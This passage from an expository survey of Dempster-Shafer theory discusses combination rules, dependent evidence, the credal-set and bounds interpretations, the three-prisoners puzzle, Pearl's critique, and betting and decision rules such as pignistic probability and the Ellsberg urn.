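In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. It has three lights, one for each diagnosis, and two branches that represent the doctors, this time with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. One branch sends 32.5 milliamps to the meningitis light and 3.6 to the tumour light. The other sends 32.5 to the concussion light and 3.6 to the tumour light. With both switched on, the meningitis and concussion lights each receive about 0.45 of the current and the tumour light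 about 0.10, while Dempster's rule would give the tumour everything. However, currents from two branches add up, so the circuit was bound to produce an average, and its result doesn't show how evidence should be combined.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule requires sources to be independent as well as reliable, because it multiplies their probabilities. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Dezert, Wang and Tchamova) quotes the condition from Shafer's 1976 book that the beliefs must come from "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies of Evidence* (Denœux, 2007) takes this to mean that no elementary item of evidence may be counted twice. Two random samples with no members in common meet the condition, but Dempster noted that the opinions of people with overlapping experience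 do not.

In one of Daniel's examples, a doctor takes two X-rays in the same session because the picture may not be sharp enough. Suppose the first gives a belief of 0.9 that a bone is broken, and the second looks the same. Dempster's rule raises the belief to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and a third picture would raise it to 0.999. But if the doctor doubts whether a dark line is a fracture or a normal groove in the bone, more pictures of the same line cannot remove that doubt, so the belief should stay at 0.9. A different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test in Daniel's example, could justify raising it.

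A second picture would help if the doubt were about blurring. Agreement adds support when the possible causes of error are separate. Daniel goes further and treats several sensors that measure one characteristic as fully dependent, even if each makes its own errors. This seems too strong, because when the only doubt is whether a sensor is broken, two sensors that break independently are like Betty and Sally, and their agreement justifies more belief than either reading alone.

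Belief functions can agree even when they come from independent evidence. An anonymous reviewer told Daniel that two belief functions with the same numbers must be copies of the same information. Daniel replies with an example about the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. A forecast from the day before, a postcard and a newspaper photograph are three pieces of evidence, even though they might all indicate sunshine and might even give identical masses.

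Critics including Dezert and Tchamova have argued that Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' theorem only if the prior is uniform. Xu and colleagues rework the critics' example, in which a hypothesis has a prior of 0.2 and three independent events would individually change its probability to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Bayes' theorem gives 0.73 for all three events together. Combining the three posteriors with Dempster's rule gives 0.14, because each posterior contains the prior, so the prior is counted three times. If you take the prior out of each posterior and include it once, Dempster's rule also gives 0.73.

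In practice, it is often impossible to say how two sources are related. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, argues that you can justify independence only by analogy with other situations where assuming it has worked. He also points out that combining a belief function with an exact copy of itself by Dempster's rule usually produces conflict. Suppose a detective puts 0.6 on Alice and 0.4 on Bob, and a colleague who has read the same file does the same. Combining the two gives a conflict of 0.48 and raises the belief in Alice's guilt to 0.69, although the colleague has added no evidence.

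Cattaneo replaces the products with the joint masses that minimize the conflict while leaving each source's own masses unchanged. If several choices do equally well, he takes the least specific result. For the two detectives, this pairs Alice with Alice and Bob with Bob, so the conflict is 0 and the beliefs stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For Zadeh's doctors, the conflict falls only from 0.9999 to 0.99. A tumour still has a belief of 1 after rescaling, so Zadeh's result does not come from assuming independence.

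### Other places to put the conflict

Most of the alternatives to Dempster's rule keep its multiplication but change what happens to the conflicting mass:

- Smets's unnormalised rule leaves the mass on the empty set, as a warning that some assumption is false.
- Ronald Yager's rule moves it to the whole frame, as if the disagreement had taught you nothing.
- Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule looks at each contradictory pair and gives its mass to the union of the two sets, on the assumption that one source is right.
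- Proportional conflict redistribution, which Dezert and Florentin Smarandache promote, returns the mass of each contradictory pair to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to their original masses.

In the usual version of the last rule, PCR5, if m12(X) is the mass that X gets from multiplication before any rescaling, then

m(X) = m12(X) + the sum of [ m1(X)² × m2(Y) / (m1(X) + m2(Y)) + m2(X)² × m1(Y) / (m2(X) + m1(Y)) ] over all sets Y that do not overlap X

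Any fraction with a denominator of 0 is left out. The rules give very different answers for Zadeh's doctors, if you take both doctors' masses as they stand:

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Empty set, 0.9999 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Whole frame, 0.9999 |
| Dubois-Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Meningitis or concussion, 0.9801; each of the other two pairs, 0.0099 |
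| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | None |

The Dubois-Prade answer is probably closest to what a sensible colleague would conclude, which is that the patient has meningitis or concussion and one of the doctors has made a mistake. The disjunctive rule, which takes the union of every pair of sets, contradictory or not, gives the same answer here. It assumes only that at least one source is reliable, but this caution has a serious drawback. Combining any opinion with a vacuous one gives a vacuous result, because the union of any set with the whole frame is the whole frame.

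In the example from Tchamova and Dezert, PCR5 lets Brown's opinion affect the result. The mass on a tumour is 0.02 when he disagrees mildly with Adams and 0.57 when he disagrees strongly. But PCR5 never treats a source as certain, so it cannot accept certain information. Suppose you give meningitis and a tumour a mass of 0.5 each, and a scan then rules out a tumour for certain. Dempster's rule gives meningitis 1, as ordinary conditioning would. PCR5 divides the contradictory 0.5 between "tumour" and "not a tumour", which leaves a mass of 0.17 on a tumour.

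Smets's rule has the strongest theoretical support of the four. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) starts from the principle that you should never believe more than the evidence justifies. It proves that Smets's rule is the least committed of the rules that work on the weights of evidence and on which vacuous evidence has no effect. The proof requires each source to leave some mass on the whole frame, but Zadeh's doctors leave none. It also does not justify the rescaling that turns Smets's rule into Dempster's and gives the tumour a belief of 1.

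### When the order of the evidence matters

A rule is associative if combining A with B and then adding C gives the same result as combining B with C and then adding A. All the rules here also treat the two sources symmetrically. Dempster's rule, Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule are associative, but Yager's rule and the Dubois-Prade rule are not. Tchamova and Dezert describe PCR5 as only "quasi-associative".

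Suppose Betty says that a limb fell on the car, Sally says that none did, and a neighbour says that one did. Each is reliable with probability 0.9. If you combine Betty's and Sally's reports first, Yager's rule assigns their conflict of 0.81 to the whole frame, and the neighbour's report then raises the belief in a fallen limb to 0.83. If you combine Betty's and the neighbour's reports first, the belief is 0.99, and Sally's report then reduces it to 0.10. The same three reports therefore support opposite decisions, depending on which is combined last. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.91 in any order.

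You can avoid this by setting the conflict aside and moving it only once all the evidence is in, which gives 0.10 in this example. However, a system that runs continuously may have no final report to wait for. Local computation, which passes summaries between small groups of questions, also depends on associativity, because it combines evidence in whatever order requires the least computation.

Denœux's cautious rule is associative, and he designed it for dependent sources rather than conflicting ones. A belief of p has a weight of evidence of −log(1 − p). When two sources support the same set, Dempster's rule adds their weights, while the cautious rule keeps the larger. Under the cautious rule, two X-rays that each give a belief of 0.9 therefore produce a combined belief of 0.9, and the result would be the same if one gave 0.9 and the other 0.6.

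The cautious rule requires some mass on the whole frame, so it can be applied to Zadeh's example only if the doctors are treated as fallible. If each doctor is reliable to degree 0.9, the rule assigns 0.471 each to meningitis and concussion, and 0.005 to a tumour. The figure for a tumour is half what Dempster's rule gives, because the cautious rule counts the doctors' shared suspicion of a tumour only once.

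As Pichon and Denœux note, no belief function leaves every other one unchanged under the cautious rule, not even the vacuous one. For example, a belief function from Denœux's paper, with the burglary suspects in place of his letters, has a mass of 0.3 on {Alice, Bob}, 0.5 on {Bob, Carol} and 0.2 on all three, so the belief that Bob did it is 0. To build this from simple pieces of evidence, you need one that supports {Alice, Bob} to degree 0.6 and one that supports {Bob, Carol} to degree 0.71. Together these would prove Bob's guilt with probability 0.43, so you also need a negative weight on Bob to cancel that out. If you then combine the result with vacuous evidence, which has a weight of 0 on everything, the cautious rule keeps the larger weight on Bob, which is 0. This removes the cancellation, and the belief that Bob did it rises from 0 to 0.43 although nobody has learned anything. The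 problem cannot arise with belief functions that have no negative weights, such as those for the X-rays or the discounted doctors, so the rule is safest with these.

### Rules that learn whom to trust

Researchers were still proposing new rules in 2026. Many of these rules adjust the sources before combining them, for example by averaging their masses or giving less weight to a source that differs from the rest. In *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that such methods judge a source only by how it compares with the others at that moment, so a source that is usually right but often disagrees with the rest would unfairly lose influence.

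Their method also weights each source by its record. It groups similar past cases and finds those in which the combined answer was wrong. A source's weight rises if it pointed towards the truth in such a case and falls if it helped cause the error, so the weight can be high for one kind of case and low for another. For a new case, the method measures how much the sources conflict and how vague they are. If the conflict is high, it relies mainly on a cautious rule like Dubois and Prade's, and otherwise mainly on a weighted consensus.

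Li and colleagues tested their method on 16 public datasets from fields such as biology and medicine, with decision trees as the sources. They compared it with eight other belief-function methods and with three versions of gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning technique that does not use belief functions. Their method had the best average rank on every measure. Its average AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 93.3 percent. They also added errors to the data and removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the historical weights reduced performance the most, lowering AUC by about 5 percent.

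That result fits Haenni's view that the main problem is knowing how far to trust each source. It is weaker evidence about the combination rule, because a classifier's label can be right even if its degrees of belief are much too high or too low. The method also needs many past cases with known answers. A hospital might have them for Adams and Brown, but for Betty's single report about a tree limb, we have only a judgement of how reliable she is.

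## Whether belief and plausibility are bounds on an unknown probability

After Betty's report, the belief that a limb fell is 0.9 and the plausibility is 1. Shafer rejected the common interpretation that the probability of a fallen limb is unknown but lies between 0.9 and 1, although Dempster's own terms, lower and upper probability, encourage it. The choice of interpretation matters in practice because bounds on a probability and strengths of evidence should change in different ways when you learn something new.

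### Credal sets and their limits

A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the same frame. It is usually convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A proposition's lower probability is the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. The lower probabilities of all the propositions make up the set's lower envelope.

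Every belief function is the lower envelope of a credal set, namely the set of all distributions that give each proposition at least its belief. The witness to the burglary gave masses of 0.5 to {Alice}, 0.3 to {Alice, Carol} and 0.2 to all three suspects. You can build a distribution in the set by dividing each mass in any way among the answers in its focal set. The probability of Alice's guilt is lowest, at 0.5, if you give the 0.3 to Carol and the 0.2 to Bob, and highest, at 1, if you give Alice everything. These limits are the belief and plausibility of her guilt. This works for any proposition, because you can move a focal set's mass out of the proposition unless the whole focal set lies inside it.

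The converse is false, because the lower probabilities of a set of distributions do not always form a belief function. Suppose you know only that no suspect's probability of guilt is above 1/2. The lower probability is then 0 for each suspect and 1/2 for each pair. As shown earlier, Möbius inversion of these numbers gives the whole frame a mass of −0.5, so they are not a belief function. Henry Kyburg showed in 1986 that belief functions are a special case of convex sets of distributions.

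How much do belief functions leave out? Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, a paper first presented in 1987, shows that they cannot represent some very simple experiments with coins. Suppose you toss a coin twice, and know only that it is not biased towards tails. Then suppose instead that you toss two different coins once each, and know the same about both. The lower probabilities are:

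| Proposition | Same coin twice | Two different coins |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads on the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both tosses alike | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on the first toss, or both alike | 0.75 | 0.5 |

For a belief function, the last number must be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. The single coin meets this condition, but the two coins do not, because if the first is fair and the second has two heads, the result is tails then heads half the time.

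Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives an example he considered more common in practice, in which you know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related. For instance, suppose you know only that Betty and Sally are each reliable with probability 0.9. The lower probability that both are reliable is 0.8, and the lower probability that at least one is reliable is 0.9. These lower probabilities do not form a belief function, which would require the second value to be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.

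Different credal sets can also have the same belief function. In Black's example, a person tosses either a fair coin or a two-headed coin twice, and you do not know how likely each choice is. Every proposition has the same limits as for the single coin of unknown bias, but the two cases differ for a bet that pays you $1 for exactly one head and costs you $2 for two tails and 10 cents for two heads. You lose on average with the fair and two-headed coins, however likely each choice is, but you gain about 18 cents on average with a single coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. Someone who keeps only the beliefs and plausibilities cannot tell these situations apart.

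### The three prisoners

So far the bounds reading is correct, if incomplete, but problems arise when you learn something new. Fagin and Halpern test it in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013, written around 1990), using a variant of Shafer's prisoner puzzle. The authorities will pardon one of Art, Bob and Carl, chosen at random, and execute the other two. The guard, who again may not reveal Art's fate, truthfully tells Art that Bob will not be pardoned.

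| Who gets the pardon | Probability | Probability that the guard names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 1/3 | α (unknown) |
| Bob | 1/3 | 0 |
| Carl | 1/3 | 1 |

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that Art gets the pardon is now

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α)

If the guard chooses at random when Art is to be pardoned, α is 1/2 and Art's chance stays at 1/3. If you know nothing about how the guard chooses, α could be anything from 0 to 1, so Art's chance could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

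Dempster's rule gives Art exactly 1/2. The mass of 1/3 on "Art gets the pardon" covers both names the guard might then give. When the guard names Bob, the rule moves all of that mass to "Art gets the pardon and the guard names Bob". Carl's 1/3 is unchanged and Bob's becomes conflict, so after rescaling Art and Carl have 1/2 each.

As Fagin and Halpern explain, 1/2 is the right answer for a guard who names Bob whenever he truthfully can. But Dempster's rule also gives 1/2 if the guard names Carl, which would be right only for a guard who names Carl whenever he can, and no guard can do both. The belief and plausibility, both 1/2, are not bounds on the probability, because they exclude 1/3, the correct value for a guard who chooses at random.

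Fagin and Halpern's alternative is to condition every distribution in the credal set and take the new limits. They prove that the result is always a belief function, and give formulas for it:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [ Bel(A and B) + Pl(not A and B) ]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / [ Pl(A and B) + Bel(not A and B) ]

For Art, with B standing for "the guard names Bob", these give 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0 and (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a plausibility of Pl(A and B) / Pl(B) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The two methods can differ only when a focal set lies partly inside B, as the one for Art's pardon does. Dempster's rule moves all of that set's mass into B, while the Fagin-Halpern rule allows any part of it to be there.

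The Fagin-Halpern rule gives correct bounds, but it has three drawbacks. First, the bounds can widen. Art's chance was exactly 1/3 and now ranges from 0 to 1/2, although the guard may have told him nothing useful. This is the dilation that Smith objected to in credal sets. Second, the order in which you learn things can change the result, because keeping only the bounds after each step loses information about the set. Third, the rule needs the belief in B to be above 0. It gives no answer when Alice turns out to have an alibi, because the witness had given "not Alice" a belief of 0. Dempster's rule raised the belief in Carol's guilt to 0.6 in the same case.

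### Generalised probability or a measure of evidence

In a companion paper, published in full in 1992, Halpern and Fagin blamed many of the known problems with belief functions on confusing two uses of them. A belief function can be a generalised probability, which describes what you think after considering everything you know. It can also measure a piece of evidence by describing how that evidence should change what you think. You can condition a generalised probability on new information, but Dempster's rule makes sense only for combining evidence.

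An example from Black shows the difference. Two experimenters each give a coin a 0.25 probability of landing heads, and Dempster's rule combines their opinions into 0.1. This is absurd if both have measured how often the coin lands heads, because they agree on 0.25. But suppose the coin has already landed, and each has an independent clue that is three times as likely if it shows tails. Together the clues are nine times as likely if it shows tails, so with an even prior the probability of heads is 0.1.

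The same is true of Betty and Sally. If each report established only that the probability of a fallen limb is at least 0.9, the two together would establish no more than that. The combined belief of 0.99 makes sense because the reports are separate pieces of evidence.

We can also treat the guard's answer as evidence. If the guard chooses at random, this evidence assigns a mass of 0.5 to {Carl} and 0.5 to {Art, Carl}. The plausibilities are 0.5 for Art, 0 for Bob and 1 for Carl, which match the probabilities that the guard would name Bob in each case. Combining this evidence with the prior of 1/3 for each prisoner correctly leaves Art's chance at 1/3. The earlier calculation with Dempster's rule gave 1/2 because it left out how the guard chooses.

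In his 1992 *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl imagined a prisoner who asks 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and gets the same name from all of them. In the pardon version, if they all name Bob, you would suspect that they never name Carl because he has the pardon. If the guards choose at random, ten such answers lower Art's chance to 1 in 1,025. Conditioning by Dempster's rule without a model of the guards leaves his chance at 1/2 however many he asks. The credal set's range also stays at 0 to 1/2 as long as the set allows for guards who all name Bob whenever they can. Pearl concluded that it is better to assume some reasonable account of how the guards choose than to do without one.

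Shafer agreed that Dempster's rule does not apply to the puzzle as usually told. He distinguished transitory from permanent connections between the states of the evidence and the question. Betty's connection to the car is transitory because it depends on what she happened to say. A random choice of prisoner has a permanent connection to the prisoners' fate because it settles their fate every time. Shafer advised against using Dempster's rule to combine belief functions if more than one of them rests on a permanent connection. Even if only one does, his condition about systematic bias still applies, and the guard, who never names Art, fails it. Pearl found the distinction hard to define and asked for a precise test that would exclude the prisoner puzzle without excluding most practical uses of the rule.

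### Pearl's objection

Pearl objected more generally that belief measures provability, when people usually care about truth. A mechanic looking for a faulty part, for example, cares whether the part is faulty, not whether it can be proved faulty.

When rules have exceptions, belief can fall well below the lowest possible probability. Suppose a patient has either hepatitis or cirrhosis, but you do not know which. Hepatitis leads to a certain complication with probability 0.9, and cirrhosis with probability 0.7, so the probability of the complication is at least 0.7 whichever disease the patient has. Builders of belief-function systems usually wrote each rule as a clause, such as "no hepatitis, or the complication", and gave it a mass equal to the strength of the rule. You can then prove the complication only if both rules hold, so the belief is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. More detailed knowledge can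 lower the belief further. In one of Pearl's examples, replacing a single rule with four more specific ones reduces it from 0.63 to 0.06.

Exceptions also cause trouble when one class is part of another. Suppose one rule says that birds fly and another that penguins do not, each with a strength of 0.9. If Tweety is a penguin and a bird, the rules contradict each other just as Betty and Sally did, and the belief that she flies is 0.474. People would let the penguin rule override the bird rule because all penguins are birds. But adding that fact leaves the belief at 0.474, since you already know that Tweety is both.

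You can handle the exception by restricting the rule to typical birds and adding that penguins are not typical. Smets proposed a solution of this kind. Pearl replied that it creates a new problem. Suppose Tim is a bird who looks like a penguin, which supports his being one to degree 0.9. Suppose also that any bird is typical with probability 0.9. These two now conflict, and the belief that Tim is a penguin drops from 0.9 to 0.474 merely because most birds are typical.

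In another of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2, but his belief in winning is 0 because neither result of the toss proves that he will win. His belief rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey. Pearl thought that if your belief would be the same whichever answer you got, it should have that value already.

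The lower bound of 0 is valid but lower than necessary. It would be the right bound if the sandwich could depend on the coin in a way that made the guess always fail. Similarly, 0.63 would be right if patients always had whichever disease was not going to cause the complication. You know that no such connection exists, but the belief function does not include this information. Pearl shows that no belief function can represent both complete ignorance about the sandwich and the fact that the guess has exactly a 1/2 chance of being right.

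### Is provability the wrong question?

Shafer replied that belief cannot be a lower bound on a probability when evidence for that probability is missing, as in Betty's case, because "There is no P(A)." He accepted describing belief as "probability of provability" only with reservations, because the phrase suggests that listening to witnesses like Betty would, 90 percent of the time, prove that a limb had fallen.

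He also rejected the principle behind the sandwich example. He argued that it is convincing only if you know in advance that you will learn exactly one of two things, which in ordinary life you don't. That is a fair point about ordinary life, but in the example Paul does know that the sandwich is either ham or turkey.

Pearl was not persuaded by the claim that some probabilities do not exist. He saw probabilities as useful constructions, like mass, and people do not conclude that an object has no mass when they cannot weigh it. Assuming a value for a missing probability lets you keep using what you do know, such as that the coin is unrelated to the sandwich.

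Smets, who took degrees of belief as basic, went further than Shafer. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000), he describes a witness, reliable with probability 0.7, who says that a killer was male. A Bayesian who starts with even odds, and keeps them if the witness is unreliable, gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets holds that the evidence justifies only the 0.7, and that the other 0.15 would matter only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male.

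Smets defended even very low beliefs in this way. In one example, someone will choose one of three potential killers, each of whom will use a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife otherwise. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008, because you can be sure of a gun only if all three would use one. Smets pointed out that whoever makes the choice might be hostile and look at the weapons first. Pearl then asked what happens if you know that the choice comes before anyone selects a weapon. The probability of a gun is then 0.2 however the killer is chosen, and Pearl challenged Smets to express that knowledge with a belief function. Pearl's argument seems stronger, because the low belief allows for a chooser who has seen the weapons, and the order of events rules that out.

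Kohlas and Haenni define a degree of support as a probability of provability, so Pearl's description is not in itself a criticism. Their framework can also treat the patient better, by making "the patient has hepatitis" an assumption with an unknown probability p, independent of the other assumptions. The support for the complication is then 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p), which is never below 0.7. But this requires a set of probability distributions over the assumptions, as in Straßer and Michajlova's version, rather than a single belief function.

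### Looking for a frequency interpretation

Kłopotek and Matuszewski (2017), in *Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)*, think that if beliefs are not bounds on frequencies, they must be frequencies of something else for computers to use them on real data. They start from Shafer's formula, in which belief is the share of cases whose evidence guarantees a proposition, and find that the formula no longer holds after conditioning.

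Their example also works with a file of solved burglaries. In one case, the evidence narrowed the culprit down to Bob or Carol, and it was Carol. If we restrict the file to burglaries by Alice or Bob, ordinary conditioning drops this case. Dempster's rule keeps it because "Bob or Carol" overlaps "Alice or Bob", but changes its entry to "Bob", which is false.

They also claim that if two belief functions come from statistically independent measurements, at least one of them must be uninformative. This is too strong. One clue might sometimes rule out Bob, and an independent clue might sometimes rule out Alice, so both are informative and together point to Carol. Independence does imply that clues of this kind can never contradict each other. If they could, some combinations would never occur in the file, and the clues would not be independent.

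Kłopotek's own solution treats masses as frequencies of test results. In *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function* (2017), he describes shoppers who judge shampoo by rough tests. For example, they take television advertising as a sign of high quality and damaged packaging as a sign of suspicious quality. A bottle has only one true quality, but it can pass the tests for two. Of 723 bottles, 190 pass only the test for high quality, and another 52 pass that test and one other. The belief in high quality is therefore 190/723 = 0.26, and the plausibility is 242/723 = 0.33. Anyone can check these numbers by counting, but they are not bounds on the share of bottles that really are of high quality, because the tests can be wrong.

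On this interpretation, Dempster's rule describes what happens when someone imposes an opinion on the results. Suppose a shopper is convinced that all the shampoo is of high or moderate quality. She sets aside the 84 bottles that passed only the tests for suspicious or dangerous quality, and ignores those tests for the rest. Of the 639 bottles left, 242 now count as high quality. That proportion, 0.38, is also the result Dempster's rule gives. Kłopotek concludes that the rule incorporates "prejudices" and not evidence.

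That gives every step a meaning in terms of frequencies, but it is hard to see why anyone who wanted to know about the shampoo would use the rule. Shafer hoped for a different connection with frequencies, in which evidence accumulates on more and more related questions and degrees of belief can be compared with how often the propositions turn out to be true. In 1992 he thought there should be conditions under which this could be proved, but he had not worked them out.

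## How to bet and decide with belief functions

The Dutch book argument applies to Betty's report. If Shafer treated his beliefs of 0.9 and 0 as fair prices for buying or selling $1 tickets, a bookmaker could buy one ticket on each outcome from him for a total of $0.90, and he would lose $0.10 whatever happened to the car. Defenders of belief functions have answered this argument in several ways.

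### Separate prices for buying and selling

The bookmaker wins because Shafer sells at the same price at which he buys. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, instead define a degree of belief as the highest price a person would pay for a $1 ticket. Selling a ticket on a proposition for $0.10 has the same effect as buying a ticket on its negation for $0.90. The lowest selling price is therefore 1 minus the belief in the negation, which is the plausibility:

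| Ticket pays $1 if | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
|---|---|---|
| A limb fell | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| No limb fell | $0 | $0.10 |

A bookmaker now has to pay $1.10 to buy both tickets and gets only $0.90 for selling them. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that nobody can force a sure loss on a person who accepts every bet that is certain to win, ignores the size of the stakes, and accepts two bets together if she accepts each separately. Her prices have to be probabilities only if she buys and sells each bet at the same price.

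Some prices avoid a sure loss without being belief functions. An example is the earlier set of numbers for Alice, Bob and Carol, 0 for each suspect and 0.5 for each pair. To exclude such prices, Kerkvliet and Meester compare what tickets guarantee to someone with incomplete knowledge, adding up the guarantee on each ticket separately:

| What you know | One ticket on each pair | One ticket on each suspect and one on all three |
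|---|---|---|
| Who did it | $2 | $2 |
| That it was one of two people | $1 | $1 |
| Only that it was one of the three | $0 | $1 |

The tickets in the last column never guarantee less than the tickets on pairs, so a person should be willing to pay at least as much for them. At the prices above, however, she would pay only $1 for them and $1.50 for the tickets on pairs. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that the prices that pass every test of this kind are exactly the belief functions.

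This condition is harder to defend than avoiding a sure loss. Both collections of tickets always pay exactly $2, and breaking the condition does not expose a person to a sure loss. Kerkvliet and Meester find the condition very reasonable but accept that any requirement beyond avoiding sure losses is debatable.

Using your belief as the price for a bet may also be risky once you have learned something. In Kerkvliet and Meester's 2015 example, two croupiers each toss a fair coin, and each has some chance, say 0.2, of being able to change the result. You learn that the two results are the same. Your belief in two heads is then 0.47. But if both croupiers choose tails whenever they can, the probability of two heads is only 0.31, so a buyer who pays $0.47 for a bet that returns $1 on two heads loses $0.16 on average. Kerkvliet and Meester would still use 0.47 for a single bet.

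A Bayesian can also object that someone who uses separate prices avoids losses by turning bets down, which isn't possible in many decisions. For example, Shafer has to either walk home to check the car or stay where he is.

### Turning beliefs into probabilities

Smets agreed with Bayesians about decisions but not about belief. Smets (2013), in *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, a paper he wrote around 1990, accepted that coherent decisions require a probability function. He denied that beliefs exist only to guide decisions. The pignistic probabilities that he used for decisions take their name from *pignus*, Latin for a bet. To convert a belief function into pignistic probabilities, you divide the mass of each focal set equally among its members:

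BetP(x) = the sum of m(A) / |A| over all focal sets A that contain x

The witness to the burglary gave masses of 0.5 to {Alice}, 0.3 to {Alice, Carol} and 0.2 to all three suspects. Alice's pignistic probability is 0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.717, Carol's is 0.217 and Bob's is 0.067. For Betty's report, the pignistic probabilities are 0.95 that a limb fell and 0.05 that none did.

Smets derived the equal division from a requirement about mixtures. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two belief functions applies. Averaging the belief functions and then converting the result must give the same probabilities as converting each one and then averaging. To meet this requirement, the conversion has to treat each focal set separately. The names of the answers should not matter, so every member of a focal set gets an equal share. Smets (2005) later argued that anyone who accepts expected utility has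 to accept the mixture requirement. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, finds that argument complex and thinks it needs further scrutiny.

It is also unclear whether the conversion avoids every Dutch book. Suppose Alice turns out to have an alibi. Conditioning the belief function and then converting it gives Carol a probability of 0.8. Conditioning the original pignistic probabilities gives her 0.217 / (0.217 + 0.067), or about 0.765. A bookmaker who knows that a bettor plans to move to 0.8 can use David Lewis's argument to construct a Dutch book against her. Denœux notes that Snow disputed Smets's claim that the conversion avoids Dutch books, and that Smets submitted a rebuttal that was never published.

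### Testing beliefs by betting against them

Bets can give a belief function meaning even if nobody offers to trade at its values. *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) takes up the French mathematician Jean Ville's idea that accepting a set of prices means judging that no strategy for betting against them will multiply the money risked by a large factor. If the prices are correct probabilities, a strategy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying the money risked by 20, so an opponent who does so gives you good reason to reject the prices.

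One bet on a car proves little, so the judgement has to cover a long series of similar cases, such as reports from many witnesses like Betty. Suppose you pay $0.90 each time for a ticket that wins if the witness's statement is true. At least 90 percent of the tickets should win, so an opponent who sells them to you should not get rich. (Shafer's paper has the opponent buying at this price, which must be a slip. With no evidence the belief is 0, and an opponent who got tickets for nothing could make a fortune.)

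This interpretation extends to Dempster's rule if you judge certain information to be irrelevant. For example, knowing what Betty said must not help anyone bet on whether she is reliable. A Bayesian disputes this. In one of the earlier Bayesian calculations, the probability of a fallen limb after her report was only 0.50. Half of the $0.90 tickets on such reports would then lose, and the opponent would make a large profit. Shafer acknowledged that cases where the judgements of irrelevance are wrong are easy to construct, and he recommended examining the judgements systematically in each application.

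### Rules for choosing

Now suppose that you have to choose between several acts, and that u(x) is the utility of an act if x is the true answer. The main rules all weight focal sets by their masses, but they value the outcomes within a focal set differently:

Pignistic expectation = the sum of m(A) × the average of u over A

Lower expectation = the sum of m(A) × the lowest value of u in A

Upper expectation = the sum of m(A) × the highest value of u in A

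Weighted mix = α × lower expectation + (1 − α) × upper expectation

The number α, between 0 and 1, is called the pessimism index. Thomas Strat interpreted it as your probability that whatever the evidence leaves open will turn out badly for you. When α is 1, the weighted mix is the lower expectation, which is also the price Kerkvliet and Meester's bettor would pay for a bet with several possible payoffs. In their 2015 paper they proved a law of large numbers showing that, over many independent repetitions, the lower expectation is the highest average payoff you can count on.

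Jean-Yves Jaffray extended the standard axioms for expected utility to belief functions and derived the weighted mix, in a form where α can vary with the outcomes. He added the axiom that if the worst and best outcomes in one set are at least as good as those in another, you should like the first set at least as much when you know nothing else. The pignistic rule violates this axiom because it also depends on the outcomes in between.

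The choice of rule hardly matters for Betty's report. A ticket that pays $1 if a limb fell has a lower expectation of $0.90, a pignistic expectation of $0.95 and an upper expectation of $1.

### The Ellsberg urn

The rules disagree about an example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball, and a ticket pays $90 if the ball has the right colour. The evidence gives a mass of 1/3 to {red} and 2/3 to {black, yellow}. If utility is proportional to money, the tickets have these values:

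| Ticket wins on | Lower | Pignistic | Upper | Mix with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $30 | $60 | $15 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $60 | $90 | $45 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

People tend to prefer betting on red to betting on black, and on black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Ranking bets by lower expectation gives both preferences, and so does the weighted mix when α is above 0.5. Someone who uses pignistic probability is indifferent in both cases. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, considers the ability to explain this aversion to unknown odds an advantage of interval-based decision rules.

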